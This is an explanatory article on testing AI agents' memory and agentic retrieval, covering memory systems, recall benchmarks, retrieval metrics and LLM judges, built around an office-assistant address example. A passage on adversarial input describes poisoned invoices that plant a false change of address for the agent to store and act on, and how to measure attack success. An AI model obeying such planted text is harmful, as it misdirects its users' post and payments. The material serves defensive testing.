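# Testing an AI agent's memory recall and its robustness to malformed and adversarial input

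## How agent memory and agentic retrieval work, and what can be tested

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model repeatedly chooses an action, such as reading a message, searching a folder or running other software, and uses the result to choose the next one. The model keeps nothing between calls. It works only from the text in its context window, which holds a limited amount and is lost when a session (one conversation or one task) ends. The usual remedy is agent memory, in which the agent saves information outside the window, in a memory store such as a database, a set of notes or a graph, and looks it up in later sessions. Many agents also do agentic retrieval, in which the model itself chooses what to search for, when to search and whether to search again. Memory and retrieval can both fail on ordinary input, by losing a fact or looking in the wrong place, and both can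 fail because the input is garbled or an attacker has tampered with it.

Suppose an office assistant is built along these lines. In March a client writes that it has moved from 12 Station Road to 48 Mill Lane, and the assistant saves the change. In May, in a new session, someone asks the assistant to post a contract to the client. The assistant also checks suppliers' invoices before payment, and some of them give the client's address as the place of delivery. So it has to produce the right address in May without the March message in its context, while also reading documents that strangers wrote.

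### Why the agent needs a store

One could skip the store and paste the whole correspondence into the context window every time. For a client with ten emails, that would probably work. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026), a survey, describes the problems that arise as the history grows. Long inputs cost more, and models recall material from the middle of a long context less reliably than material at either end. Once the history overflows the window, the agent has to condense it, and each round of summarising drops some rare details, which Du calls summarization drift. In Du's hypothetical example, an agent handles 50 exchanges a day, and after a week it has put 350 exchanges through at least three rounds of summary. An instruction from the first day never to touch the production database is the kind of detail likely to be lost. A change of address that the client mentioned once,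 in March, could be lost in the same way.

### The loop: write, manage, retrieve, answer

Du describes agent memory as a loop of writing, managing and reading, and puts it in two equations. In simplified notation they are:

a = π(x, R(M, x), g)

M′ = U(M, x, a, o, r)

Here x is the new input, M the current memory, R the search that reads from it, g the agent's goals, and π the model, which turns all this into an action a. The function U then produces the next state of the memory, M′, from the old one, the input, the action, the feedback o and any reward r. The two equations form a loop in which the agent's actions affect what it saves, which then affects its later actions, so one bad write can do damage for a long time. Splitting reading into two steps, retrieving and answering, is useful for testing because an agent can find the right memory and then ignore it.

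Mem0, a widely used open-source memory system, illustrates the writing and managing steps. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) explains that the system gives a model each new pair of messages, a running summary of the conversation and the ten previous messages, and prompts it to extract the facts worth saving. From the March email, the model should extract something like "the client's address is now 48 Mill Lane". For each extracted fact, the system fetches the ten most similar stored memories, and the model chooses one of four operations: ADD a new memory, UPDATE an old one with further detail, DELETE one that the new fact contradicts, or do nothing (NOOP). If the model only adds the new address, the store holds two addresses. The same happens if the similarity search misses the old address, because the model then has nothing to compare the new one with.

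Other systems also merge memories. For example, MemoryBank condenses repetitive daily records into summaries of events, according to *Memory in the LLM Era* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

Managing is where some of the odder failures happen. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, give the case of a very small model, Qwen-3 with 0.6 billion parameters, which chose UPDATE and overwrote a fact about the user's car with an unrelated liking for hiking. The 8-billion-parameter model of the same family left the car alone. Nobody watching from outside would have noticed the error at the time. The extracted fact looked well formed, UPDATE is a permitted choice, and later answers would still have read fluently. (Mao and colleagues studied Mem0 as it stood before version 2.0, so neither their findings nor the 2025 description should pass for an account of the current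 product.)

Retrieval usually works by similarity. An embedding model turns the query and each memory into lists of numbers, and the system returns the five or ten memories whose numbers are closest to the query's. This handles paraphrase well but exact strings less well. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* that keyword matching is often safer for identifiers and proper names, which are most of what matters on an invoice. Du points out that a user's own words often make a poor search query, because a question like "Why did that crash?" contains almost nothing that would match the crash log. "Send them the contract" would be an equally poor search for an address.

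In the last step, the answer model writes its reply with the retrieved memories in its context window. It may use them, fail to use them, or pick the wrong one of two.

### What the store holds

Designs differ in what they save, and the easiest way to see the difference is to ask what becomes of 12 Station Road.

In a store of extracted facts, such as the basic version of Mem0, a correct DELETE removes the old address. That keeps later searches clean, but the assistant can no longer look up where the client was in February. Chhikara and colleagues also built a graph version, in which people, places and things are nodes and relations such as "lives in" connect them. This version marks an outdated relation as invalid but keeps it, so the assistant can still answer questions about the past. Zep, another memory system, keeps more history. *ElephantBroker* (2026), which describes a competing design,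 reports that Zep stores the raw messages, the facts extracted from them, and summaries of related clusters, and gives each fact four timestamps. These show when the system recorded and retired the fact, and when the fact became true and stopped being true in the world. Graphs also support questions that join several facts, as *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) explains. For example, "Which suppliers deliver to clients who moved this spring?" is hard to answer from a flat list.

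*A-MEM* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) stores memories as linked notes. Each note holds the original text, a time, keywords, tags, a model-written description, an embedding and links to related notes. When a new note arrives, the model may revise the keywords, tags and descriptions of its neighbours, and each revised note replaces the old one. So the March email could change how the system describes a note from last year. This may help if the old address is now marked as out of date. But if the revision is mistaken, the tester has no earlier version to compare it with unless they have kept copies of the store.

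*MemGPT* (2023) based its memory design on operating systems, which move data between fast memory and disk. In Du's description, the context window holds what the agent needs at the moment, a searchable database holds all past messages, and an archive holds documents and long-term knowledge. The model moves material between these tiers by calling functions. Both addresses may be in the database but not in the context window. If nothing prompts the model to search for them, it will answer as though the client had never written. Du calls this failure "memory blindness".

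Wu and colleagues classify twelve such systems by the operations they perform. Ten can update an existing memory, but only five have a filtering step that removes outdated or redundant ones. A tester should therefore expect to find outdated memories. Du's example of the harm they can cause is an assistant that posts a birthday card to an old address.

### Retrieval-augmented generation, fixed and agentic

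The assistant wrote down the address but not the invoices, so reading the invoices calls for retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. In basic RAG, software splits a collection of documents into passages and indexes them in advance. When a question comes in, the system searches for the best-matching passages and places them in the model's context window, and the model answers from them. Wu and colleagues distinguish memory from RAG by purpose, with memory holding what the agent picked up from its own interactions and RAG supplying facts from outside collections. Both use much the same search machinery, but the risks differ somewhat because the agent can introduce an error when it writes a memory, while a document may already contain one when it arrives.

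Plain RAG searches once, so nothing later in the process can repair a bad first query, as Tang and colleagues observe. In agentic RAG, as they define it, the model chooses each next step based on what it has found so far. A loop that a designer scripted in advance does not qualify. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, formalise this as a sequence of choices. At each step, up to a fixed limit, the model retrieves, reasons, uses some other tool or stops, and any result is added to the text on which it bases the next choice. For example, if asked to check a supplier's latest invoice, the assistant might search for the client's name, get last year's invoice, notice the date, search again with the supplier and the month, find the right one and stop.

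Each of those choices can also go wrong. The model can stop after the first search and check the wrong invoice. Mishra and colleagues list further failures: the model can endlessly reword a query and keep fetching the same useless documents, lose track of the original task after a long run of results, or make small early errors that carry through to the end. Because each result influences the next query, one misleading document can misdirect the rest of the search. Running more searches also makes the model read more documents, which increases the chance that it reads a hostile one.

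In *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues, 2026), an agent that was free to search again did so in only 10% of cases, and 53% of the documents it then retrieved were the same as before. The experiment compared this agent, which had a single search tool, with a fixed pipeline that had separate components for deciding whether to search, rewriting the query and re-ordering the results. The agent was better at rewriting queries. Across four datasets, it scored 55.6 out of 100 for ranking relevant documents near the top, against 52.8 for the pipeline and 50.3 for plain RAG. But on the two datasets where the team compared final results, the agent scored 43.9, below plain RAG at 45.5 and the pipeline with rewriting and re-ordering at 49.5. The agent also used 3.3 times as many input tokens (the word fragments that models process) as the pipeline.

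In that paper, the agent's recall for deciding to search was 49.3% on FEVER, a set of factual claims to check against Wikipedia. Ferrazzi and colleagues attribute this to unnecessary searches, but their table implies that the agent skipped about half the searches it needed. The combined score they report works out to a precision of about 94%, so when the agent did search, it was nearly always right to. An assistant with this fault would approve invoices without opening the folder. The experiment used models of the GPT-4o and Qwen3 generation, and newer ones may well search more persistently, so it is worth measuring how often the agent being tested skips a search it needs.

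### Four questions about one wrong envelope

Suppose that in May the contract goes to 12 Station Road. The envelope looks the same whichever step failed, so a tester has to ask separately:

1. Did the assistant store the fact? Open the memory store after the March session and look for 48 Mill Lane, and for what became of the old address.
2. Did it find the fact? Check what the search returned in May, before the model wrote anything.
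3. Did it use the fact? If the new address was in the window and the old one is on the envelope, storage and search did their work and the answer model did not.
4. Does it still do all this when the input is broken or hostile? Run the same task again with a damaged request, a bad scan or a planted instruction.

A correctly addressed envelope needs the same scrutiny. If a supplier's invoice from April shows 48 Mill Lane, the assistant may have copied the address from there, so the correct result isn't evidence that it remembered. With a closed product, the tester may see only the envelope and can then answer fewer of these questions.

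### Malformed, degraded and adversarial input

The fourth question covers three kinds of trouble, which differ in their cause and in what the tester controls.

| Input | Cause | What the tester sets | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed | An accident that leaves the input broken, incomplete or garbled | Which fault occurs, and where | The invoice file breaks off halfway through the delivery address |
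| Degraded | Wear, age or clutter; the text remains readable but is poorer evidence | How far the quality falls below a clean version | An old invoice showing 12 Station Road turns up among the search results |
| Adversarial | A person who wants a particular outcome | The attacker's goal, knowledge and access | A line on an invoice announces that the client has moved again, to an address the attacker controls |

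The distinction between accidents and attacks matters a great deal in testing, even though the input text may be identical. It matters much more than the blurry distinction between malformed and degraded input. An old invoice can resurface because somebody filed it badly or because somebody sent it again on purpose. Accidents have a frequency, so a tester can sample them and calculate a meaningful average failure rate. An attacker tries variations and keeps whichever works, so averaging over randomly chosen attacks will tend to make a system look safer than it is against a real attacker.

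Poisoned content is text that an attacker plants in a document, a tool's output or a memory to change what the agent says or does. If the agent saves a false address from a poisoned invoice to its memory store, the attack can affect later sessions.

### Attack success rate and utility

Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent says or does what the attacker wanted. If a tester sends 50 invoices with the false change of address and the assistant adopts it 10 times, the rate is 20%. Utility is how well the agent does its legitimate work, for instance the share of genuine invoices it processes correctly. A tester can measure utility with or without an attack under way.

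A low attack success rate can result from incompetence, which only the utility figure will show. An assistant that refuses to open invoices has a rate of zero and is useless. Other cases are less obvious. Suppose the assistant in the example searches so poorly that it opened only 12 of the 50 planted invoices, then obeyed 10 of them. That is 20% of the invoices planted but 83% of those it read. Improving the search will raise the attack success rate, even though the model treats what it reads exactly as before.

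Utility alone is also misleading, because a run can count as both a completed task and a successful attack. For example, the assistant can process an invoice perfectly but also change the client's address. An attack can also fail to achieve its goal and still do harm, if the planted line confuses the assistant so badly that it leaves the invoice unprocessed. The attack success rate does not measure this harm. It appears only as a gap between utility without an attack and utility under attack, so a tester needs both figures alongside the attack success rate.

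## Building a recall test

In a recall test, an agent works through a history of past sessions and then answers questions about what they contained. Before running the agent, the tester chooses the facts, writes a history that reveals them, writes the questions, marks the passages that support each answer (the gold evidence), and checks that someone given those passages can answer the questions. If the tester instead writes the conversations first and looks for questions in them afterwards, the accuracy of the answer key depends on how well someone reads the conversations.

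### Fixing the facts and writing the history

Suppose the client in the earlier example moves twice. Before writing a single email, the tester lists the addresses with the dates on which each is true:

- 12 Station Road, until 2 March
- 48 Mill Lane, from 3 March to 14 June
- 5 Quay Street, from 15 June

The tester also decides that the client left Station Road because its lease ran out, and that the client never gives a reason for leaving Mill Lane.

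The history then has to include these facts. On 3 March the client writes that its lease has run out and that it has moved from 12 Station Road to 48 Mill Lane. On Tuesday 9 June, in the middle of a complaint about a late invoice, it asks for post to go to 5 Quay Street from Monday. Mentioning the second move in a message about something else makes the test harder and more realistic. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same method. The model playing the user might ask for help with car insurance and mention only in passing that it has bought a car, so the assistant has to notice the fact before it can save it.

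Filler sessions go around these two emails to give the agent something to search through. LongMemEval took part of its filler from public chat collections, and Pakhomov, Nijkamp and Xiong (2025), in *Convomem Benchmark*, object that a system could pick out the evidence by its style. They don't show that any system does this, and the rest of LongMemEval's filler came from simulated chats much like the evidence. Still, generating filler and evidence in the same way, as they did for their own test, ConvoMem, easily avoids the problem. The filler also must not contradict the list, because even one invoice showing the client at a fourth address would make the answer key unreliable.

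Names and addresses in a recall test should be fictional. *Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026) cites a test called MemGym, on which leading models scored 70 to 85% from their training alone when the names were real.

### Six questions from two moves

On 1 July, with both emails in the past, the tester asks six questions.

| Type | Question | Gold answer | Gold evidence | Likely wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
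| Single fact | Why did the client leave Station Road? | Its lease ran out | 3 March email | "I don't know" |
| Two-session combination | How many times has the client moved this year? | Twice | Both emails | Once |
| Date | When did the Quay Street address take effect? | 15 June | 9 June email | 9 June |
| Current value | Where should the contract go? | 5 Quay Street | 9 June email | 48 Mill Lane |
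| Former value | Where was the client in April? | 48 Mill Lane | 3 March email | 5 Quay Street |
| Abstention | Why did the client leave Mill Lane? | The history gives no reason | None | Its lease ran out |

The last column is worth filling in because a wrong answer is often a clue to its cause. An agent that counts one move has probably lost or overwritten the other. If it gives the right current address but puts the client in Quay Street in April, it has kept the latest value and lost the dates. The abstention question is difficult because the store holds a reason for a different move.

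Some gold answers also depend on when the tester asks. If the tester asks on 1 May where to send the contract, the gold answer is 48 Mill Lane, which the tester can look up in the dated list without rereading the emails.

An agent ought to remember more than facts like an address. LongMemEval and ConvoMem also test recall of the user's preferences and of things the assistant said, such as which software it recommended. ConvoMem also tests implicit connections. For example, a user mentions a broken ankle and some weeks later asks what to do at the weekend. A good answer leaves out hiking without the user having to mention the ankle again. No single phrase is correct here, so the tester has to write a description of a good answer.

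### Checking that the questions work

A model that writes the history will leave some facts out and make others up. Spencer has a second model confirm that each listed fact appears in the text, and regenerates the text if one is missing. He acknowledges that this doesn't catch made-up facts. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, check for both problems. Three models must agree that a conversation contains the intended change and no extra detail. People then read 5% of the conversations for each simulated user, and send the whole batch back if they find a single inconsistency.

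The tester should next give a model only the gold evidence and ask each question. If the model fails, the question is faulty or too hard for that model, so the tester would learn little about memory from a wrong answer in the real test. When Wu, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o only the sessions that held the evidence, it answered 87.0% of LongMemEval's questions correctly, or 92.4% if it made notes first. Even with perfect retrieval, then, it would have got about 8% to 13% of the questions wrong.

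Spencer used a looser check, in which a model read the whole history, and 215 of 220 questions passed. For the other five, the only evidence was email from a third party, such as a relative, and the model declined to state its contents as fact. The office assistant's only source for the new address is also an email from outside, so the tester has to decide in advance whether the assistant should answer "5 Quay Street" or "the client says 5 Quay Street".

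If a question combines sessions, the tester also has to check that each piece of evidence is necessary. If the June email said "we have moved again", a reader could guess the number of moves without seeing the March email. Pakhomov and colleagues accepted such questions only if models could answer them with all the relevant messages but not with some of them missing. Fewer than 5% of their generated examples passed all their checks, so a tester may have to discard most of what is generated.

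Finally, it's worth asking the questions with no history. In Spencer's experiment, an agent with no memory got 15.2% right, probably in large part because "I don't know" is the correct answer to an abstention question.

### The tests in common use

Most testers start from a published benchmark, usually LoCoMo, which Maharana, Lee and colleagues introduced in *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (2024). They gave simulated speakers personalities and a dated graph of life events, had models write the speakers' conversations, and had people check and edit the results. The version in general use has 10 dialogues and 1,986 questions. According to *AMA* (2026), which describes a newer memory system, each dialogue averages about 27 sessions and 16,600 tokens. Of the questions, 841 ask for a single fact, 282 require combining several facts, 321 concern time, and 96 require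 general knowledge in addition to the dialogue.

That leaves 446 questions, more than a fifth of the total, which the dialogues don't answer. Most papers drop them. *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026) explains that most of the methods it compares don't support such questions, and that the questions mainly test whether a system can detect an unanswerable query. *RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory* (October 2026) still reported results only on the remaining 1,540. Without the unanswerable questions, the test doesn't penalize an agent that makes up an address whenever it can't find one. LoCoMo is also of little use for testing recall of changing facts. Uddin and colleagues counted no questions in it that depend on an update, so it has no real counterpart to the questions about current and former addresses.

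LongMemEval-S, the shorter version of LongMemEval, does test updates. It has 500 questions, 30 of them unanswerable, and each comes with its own history of about 115,000 tokens. Wu, Wang and colleagues began with a list of 164 user attributes, had a model draft questions about them, and had experts rewrite the questions and break each answer into evidence statements. They generated the sessions only after that. Because each question has its own history, a memory system has to process about 57 million tokens to answer all 500. *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2025) reduces this by merging the material into five histories of about 355,000 tokens each, with 300 questions between them.

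Their own benchmark, MemoryAgentBench, includes that set and has 2,071 questions in all. It feeds the agent text in pieces, so the agent has to decide what to keep as it goes along. Hu and colleagues divide memory into four competencies:

- Accurate retrieval means finding the right passage in documents, chats or novels.
- Test-time learning means picking up a skill from examples in the history, such as sorting bank customers' requests into 77 categories.
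- Long-range understanding means drawing on the whole history, for instance to summarise a novel.
- Selective forgetting means preferring a new fact to an old one that it contradicts.

To test selective forgetting, Hu and colleagues took pairs of contradictory facts, put the newer version later in the text and told the agent to prefer it. Spencer quotes their scores on the direct questions as 18.0 out of 100 for Mem0 and 7.0 for Zep. These scores are very low, but the older fact in each pair is true and the newer one is false, so an agent that gives the old answer may be drawing on the model's training rather than an outdated memory. Testing with an invented client address avoids this problem.

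The scores from 2024 are out of date. That year, GPT-4o answered 60.6% of LongMemEval-S questions correctly when given the full history. *EvalMem* (2026) compares seven newer memory systems, which scored between 55.4% and 82.6% on LongMemEval-S, with an average of 73.4%. On LoCoMo, with the unanswerable questions included, they scored between 60.2% and 75.3%, with an average of 68.1%. Current models could probably score well above these figures, because GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, wrote the answers. Replacing it with GPT-4.1 raised the LoCoMo average to 70.9%.

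### When a test stops testing memory

If a history fits in the context window, the agent can pass by reading all of it, and the score then measures reading rather than recall from a memory store. LoCoMo's dialogues have long been short enough for this, and LongMemEval-S takes up little more than a tenth of a million-token window. Real histories can be just as short. Pakhomov and colleagues estimate that someone who talked to an assistant for an hour a day would produce about 100,000 tokens in four weeks.

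One comparison of Mem0 with pasting every past conversation into the prompt used ConvoMem, which has 75,336 questions. With fewer than 150 conversations, pasting scored 70 to 82% and Mem0 30 to 45%. Those scores come from the harder questions. On plain facts about the user, the gap was smaller, with Mem0 starting at 77.5% and pasting at 94.7%. The gap widened when an answer depended on several messages. At 300 conversations, Mem0 answered 61% of the questions that needed one message but only 25% of those that needed six, while pasting stayed at about 83%.

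The 150-conversation mark is based on cost and delay. Full context was still more accurate than retrieval at 300 conversations, but each answer cost up to 95 times as much as one from Mem0 and took 23 seconds, against Mem0's 3 to 7. The mark will move as prices and speeds change. Mem0 was also the only off-the-shelf retrieval system in the comparison, and another might have done better.

A tester should therefore run the same questions with the full history in the prompt, if it fits. If this matches or beats the memory system, the system may still be worth having because it is cheaper, but the test gives no evidence that it remembers better. An agent using ordinary file operations is an even simpler baseline and can also be informative. Pakhomov and colleagues cite a result in which one scored 74% on LoCoMo, as good as or better than purpose-built memory systems.

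Recall tests also become less useful when scores approach the maximum. Two systems that both answer nearly everything correctly are hard to tell apart, and some of their remaining errors may be mistakes in the answer key. An audit that Spencer cites found errors in 6.4% of LoCoMo's answer key, so a system with perfect memory would not score 100%. Harder questions would help, and both older benchmarks could include more of them. Uddin and colleagues found that 94% of LoCoMo's questions and 85% of LongMemEval's need evidence from no more than two sessions.

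### Dated facts and longer use

Spencer's test is designed to test how well memory systems work over time. A program first writes a life script for each fictional user. Every fact in the script has a start and end date, a label for how quickly it is likely to change, and a source, which may be a chat, a sent email or a received email. A model then turns the script into chats and emails, and templates turn the script into questions and answers.

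This repairs a weakness of benchmarks whose makers extract the answers from finished conversations. (Spencer puts LongMemEval in that group, somewhat unfairly, since its experts wrote the questions before the sessions existed.) The dates also let him ask the same kinds of question at several points in a history. He did this for six simulated users after three, six and nine weeks, with 324 marked answers in each cell:

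| What the agent reads from | Week 3 | Week 6 | Week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A summary of limited size | 81.2% | 79.6% | 78.4% |
| Similarity search over all records | 75.3% | 68.8% | 74.7% |
| A graph of facts and their sources | 75.9% | 79.0% | 90.4% |
| A graph and a summary together | 80.2% | 85.8% | 93.2% |
| The full history | 82.4% | 85.8% | 88.9% |

The limited summary beats the graph by about five points at three weeks but is twelve points behind by nine weeks. Choosing between them based on the three-week results would therefore mean picking the wrong one for a long-lived assistant.

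The summary's fixed budget seems to be the cause, since the model that maintains it drops old material to make room for new. On questions about the earliest weeks, the summary's accuracy fell from 96.3% to 72.2%, while the graph's rose from 94.4% to 100%. Agents that read the full history kept nearly all of this early material, so the length of the history did not cause the drop. Similarity search also did badly on early facts, even though it deleted nothing, because newer records on similar subjects crowded out the old ones.

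The test had only six users, and their complete histories ran to between about 2,800 and 5,200 tokens, which any current model could read in one go. The summary ran out of room after a few weeks because its token budget was tiny. A real assistant would have a larger budget and might take months or years to hit the same problem, so the nine weeks shouldn't be taken literally. When a second model marked the answers, the reversal between the summary and the graph held for all six users, but the combined system's lead over the full history did not hold. Spencer distributes the combined system as an open-source library and designed it after seeing an earlier version fail on his shorter test, although the users in the nine-week test were new.

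It makes sense to ask the office assistant the questions at several points, up to the longest expected period of use, and to include some about the first few sessions. "Why did the client leave Station Road?" is a much better test in December than in April because the assistant has had to retain the answer for longer.

### Conversations that depend on the system

*MemoryArena* (2026) notes that most memory tests use a fixed history. The tester writes every turn in advance, including the assistant's, and each system receives the same text. Fixed histories take few resources and make systems easy to compare. In real conversations, though, the assistant's replies affect what the user says next. One assistant might respond to the news of the move by asking whether invoices should go to Quay Street too, while another might say "noted" and learn nothing more.

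In DynaMem-Bench, which accompanies *EvalMem*, the tested system takes part in the conversations. The benchmark starts with a hidden record of each simulated user's life, including facts that change, changes that trigger others, and facts that return to an earlier value. Each session has a list of facts the user must mention, all of them new or just changed. Every system gets the same opening message. A model playing the user then responds to whatever the system says, and a tracker crosses off facts as the user mentions them. If a required fact, such as a new address, hasn't come up by the time the conversation is nearly over, the simulated user states it outright.

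The systems have different conversations but receive the same required facts, though perhaps not in equally difficult forms. A fact that the user states outright in the final turn could be easier to save than one buried in a complaint about an invoice, which might give a small advantage to assistants that converse poorly.

The tester asks the questions at the end of each session through a read-only channel, so that they don't enter the memory store. This matters in any test with questions partway through. If the agent saves the exchange "Where is the client now?" and "5 Quay Street", it may later retrieve its own answer instead of the email. If that answer was wrong, the test has added a false memory to the store. When a product has no read-only mode, the tester can copy the store, run the questions against the copy and then delete it.

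DynaMem-Bench has 962 questions about 10 simulated users, 172 of them unanswerable. All seven systems did worse on it than on LoCoMo, averaging 60.8% against 68.1%. The gap can't be attributed to the live conversation alone, because DynaMem-Bench also has far more changing facts. Accuracy was lowest, at 47.3%, on questions about facts that had gone back to an earlier value. A tester could add such a case to the address example by having the client return to 12 Station Road in the autumn. A system that had deleted the address or marked it as obsolete would have to restore it.

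Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on how the agent gets its information. A fixed history is adequate for an assistant that mostly reads mail, because a client's email about a move would be the same whatever the assistant had said the week before. It's less suitable for an assistant that learns mainly by talking to people.

### Penalising outdated memories

An answer that contains the right fact can still do harm if it also contains a wrong one. If someone asks for the client's address and the assistant gives both 5 Quay Street and 48 Mill Lane, when only one is correct, a marker that checks only for the correct address will pass the answer. The Memora benchmark by Uddin and colleagues (not the memory system of the same name) deducts marks for including the wrong address.

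Its histories cover a week, a month or a quarter in the lives of ten simulated professionals, with an average of 155, 615 and 1,991 sessions. A simulator records the state of the user's information before and after each session. From this record the authors derive two kinds of criteria for each question: what the answer must include, and what outdated material it must leave out. Their score, Forgetting-Aware Memory Accuracy, is:

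FAMA = max(0, MPA − λ(1 − FAA))

MPA is the share of required items that the answer includes, and FAA is the share of outdated items that it leaves out. The weight λ is the number of outdated items divided by the total number of criteria.

Suppose someone asks the assistant for a contact sheet. It must include the Quay Street address, a contact name and a billing email, and must leave out the two old addresses. The assistant includes all three required items but also lists 48 Mill Lane. MPA is then 1, FAA is 1/2 and λ is 2/5, so the score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Without the penalty it would be 1. Arguably 0.8 is still too generous, since someone using the sheet may send post to the wrong building. A tester who cares mainly about such errors should report FAA separately. The criteria also need careful wording so that they don't penalize acceptable statements such as "it moved from Mill Lane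 in June".

The penalty can change which system ranks first. Over the monthly histories, the memory systems MemoryOS, A-Mem and Nemori scored 112.8, 112.0 and 105.4 out of 300 for including the right material. After the penalty, Nemori led with 90.0, followed by MemoryOS with 84.4 and A-Mem with 82.5.

A small penalty doesn't always mean good memory, however. For language models that read the history directly, the average penalty fell from 32.6 points on the weekly histories to 17.8 on the quarterly ones. Uddin and colleagues attribute the drop to histories that no longer fit in the context window, so the models missed both old and new facts. For the memory agents, the penalty rose from 18.2 to 29.5 as outdated material built up in their stores.

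Memora's results complicate the ConvoMem finding. Its weekly histories have about 155 sessions, close to the 150 mark, but on plain recall questions the six memory agents scored between 40 and 72 out of 100, while models reading the history directly scored between 20 and 28. The agents did better even though GPT-4o-mini wrote their answers and the models reading directly included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two tests differ in session length and in how much they require in one answer, and Memora also deducts points for outdated facts, so it's hard to say which difference matters most. But the number of conversations is a poor guide to whether an agent needs a memory store, and a tester would do better to run the full-history comparison on their own data.

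Systems score very low on Memora's questions that require reasoning over several memories, such as how much of a monthly budget remains. The best score on the weekly histories was 30 out of 100, and several systems scored zero on the monthly histories. Scores this low make systems hard to compare, so a tester would need to include some easier questions of this kind.

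## Scoring answers and checking the scorer

Testers score two things for each question: the records that the search returned and the reply that the answer model wrote. They can score the records by counting, but scoring the reply takes judgement. They usually give that job to another language model, so they also have to check that model's scoring.

### Marking the search

The question "How many times has the client moved this year?" has both of the client's emails as gold evidence. Suppose the search returns five records in this order:

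1. An email about a meeting that has moved to Thursday
2. The client's email of 9 June
3. A supplier's change of address
4. The client's email of 3 March
5. A query about a delivery

The standard measures look at the first k results, where k is usually the number of records that the answer model receives.

| Measure | Calculation | Top 3 | Top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall@k | Gold records in the top k ÷ all gold records | 1/2 = 0.50 | 2/2 = 1.00 |
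| Precision@k | Gold records in the top k ÷ k | 1/3 = 0.33 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| Reciprocal rank | 1 ÷ rank of the first gold record | 1/2 = 0.50 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| nDCG@k | Discounted score of this list ÷ score of a perfect list | 0.63/1.63 = 0.39 | 1.06/1.63 = 0.65 |

The last of these, normalised discounted cumulative gain, gives a gold record at rank i a score of 1/log₂(i + 1). That is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.43 for fourth, so this list's total is 1.06. A perfect list would have the two emails in first and second place, for a total of 1.63.

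Mean reciprocal rank is the average of the reciprocal ranks over all questions, with 0 for any question where the search found no gold record. If the search puts the right email first for a second question, the mean over the two is 0.75. This measure ignores everything after the first gold record. The first question would still score 0.50 if the search had missed the March email, even though the agent would then probably answer "once". Recall is therefore a better measure for questions that combine sessions.

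But papers define recall differently. *AgentMemBench* (Cherif, 2026) describes recall@k in words as whether the gold passage is among the top k, then gives the formula in the table. The description and the formula agree only when there is a single gold passage. *LazyMem* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter measure, the share of questions for which the search found all the gold evidence. For the top three results above, the description gives 1, the formula gives 0.5 and the *LazyMem* measure gives 0.

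The tester also has to decide what counts as finding a gold record when the store no longer holds the original text. In Cherif's test, each stored item has a label showing which session and turn it came from, and a summary inherits the labels of the turns it condenses. These labels make different stores comparable, but a summary that reduced the March email to "client discussed its premises" would still count as a hit. Also checking that the retrieved text contains the address would catch this.

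Missing evidence usually reduces accuracy more than irrelevant text does. Yu and colleagues gave an answer model the complete gold evidence for 40 questions, and it answered 77.5% correctly. With one gold message removed, accuracy fell to 18.0%. Adding five irrelevant messages made no detectable difference, but adding all the surrounding conversation, which brought the average input to about 30,000 tokens, cut accuracy to 42.5%. A tester can therefore tolerate fairly low precision, within limits. In *EvalMem*'s comparison of seven memory systems, raising k from 10 to 20 increased the share of questions for which the search found the evidence from 65.2% to 71.8% but lowered the share answered correctly from 68.1% to 65.9%.

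### Matching the words of the answer

The simplest way to mark an answer is exact match, which gives 1 if the answer is the same as the gold answer and 0 otherwise. Token F1 gives partial marks for shared words:

P = shared words ÷ words in the answer

R = shared words ÷ words in the gold answer

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

Before comparing, the scoring program normally puts everything in lower case and removes punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the".

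| Gold answer | Agent's answer | Right? | Exact match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Quay Street | 5 Quay Street | Yes | 1 | 1.00 |
| 5 Quay Street | Send it to 5 Quay Street. | Yes | 0 | 0.67 |
| 5 Quay Street | 15 Quay Street | No | 0 | 0.67 |
| 15 June | The Monday after the 9 June email | Yes | 0 | 0.29 |
| 15 June | 9 June | No | 0 | 0.50 |

A correct answer written as a polite sentence gets the same F1 as an answer that would send the contract to the wrong building. On the date question, the wrong answer scores higher than the correct one because one of the two words in "9 June" matches the gold answer, compared with one of the five words in the correct reply.

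Word matching is still useful because it costs almost nothing to run and gives the same answer the same mark every time. If the tester can make the agent fill in a form whose only field is the address, exact match is probably enough. Word matching works badly on free text, and worst on abstention questions, because an agent can say "I don't know" in many ways.

*A-TMA* (Shi, Tang and Tung, 2026) reports both token F1 and LLM-judge verdicts on LoCoMo, and the two often rank systems differently. On single-fact questions, AriadneMem had the highest F1, 0.27, but the judge passed only 17% of its answers, compared with 56% for Mem0, whose F1 was 0.05. On questions about time, Mem0 had an F1 of 0.02 and a judged accuracy of 74%.

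A low F1 with a high judged score can mean that the answers are correct but wordy, or that the judge is lenient, and somebody has to read the answers to find out which. Yu and colleagues also tested Mem0 on LoCoMo's time questions, and their judge passed only 15% of its answers. They used a larger answer model, a different judge and only two of the ten dialogues, any of which could account for some of the gap between the two judged scores.

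### Setting up a judge

An LLM judge usually receives the question, the gold answer and the agent's answer, and replies "correct" or "wrong". Judged accuracy is the share of answers marked correct. Yu and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, with the benchmarks' published prompts, and did not show it which system had written each answer. They ran it at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's output most repeatable, though a judge's verdicts on the same answer can still differ between runs.

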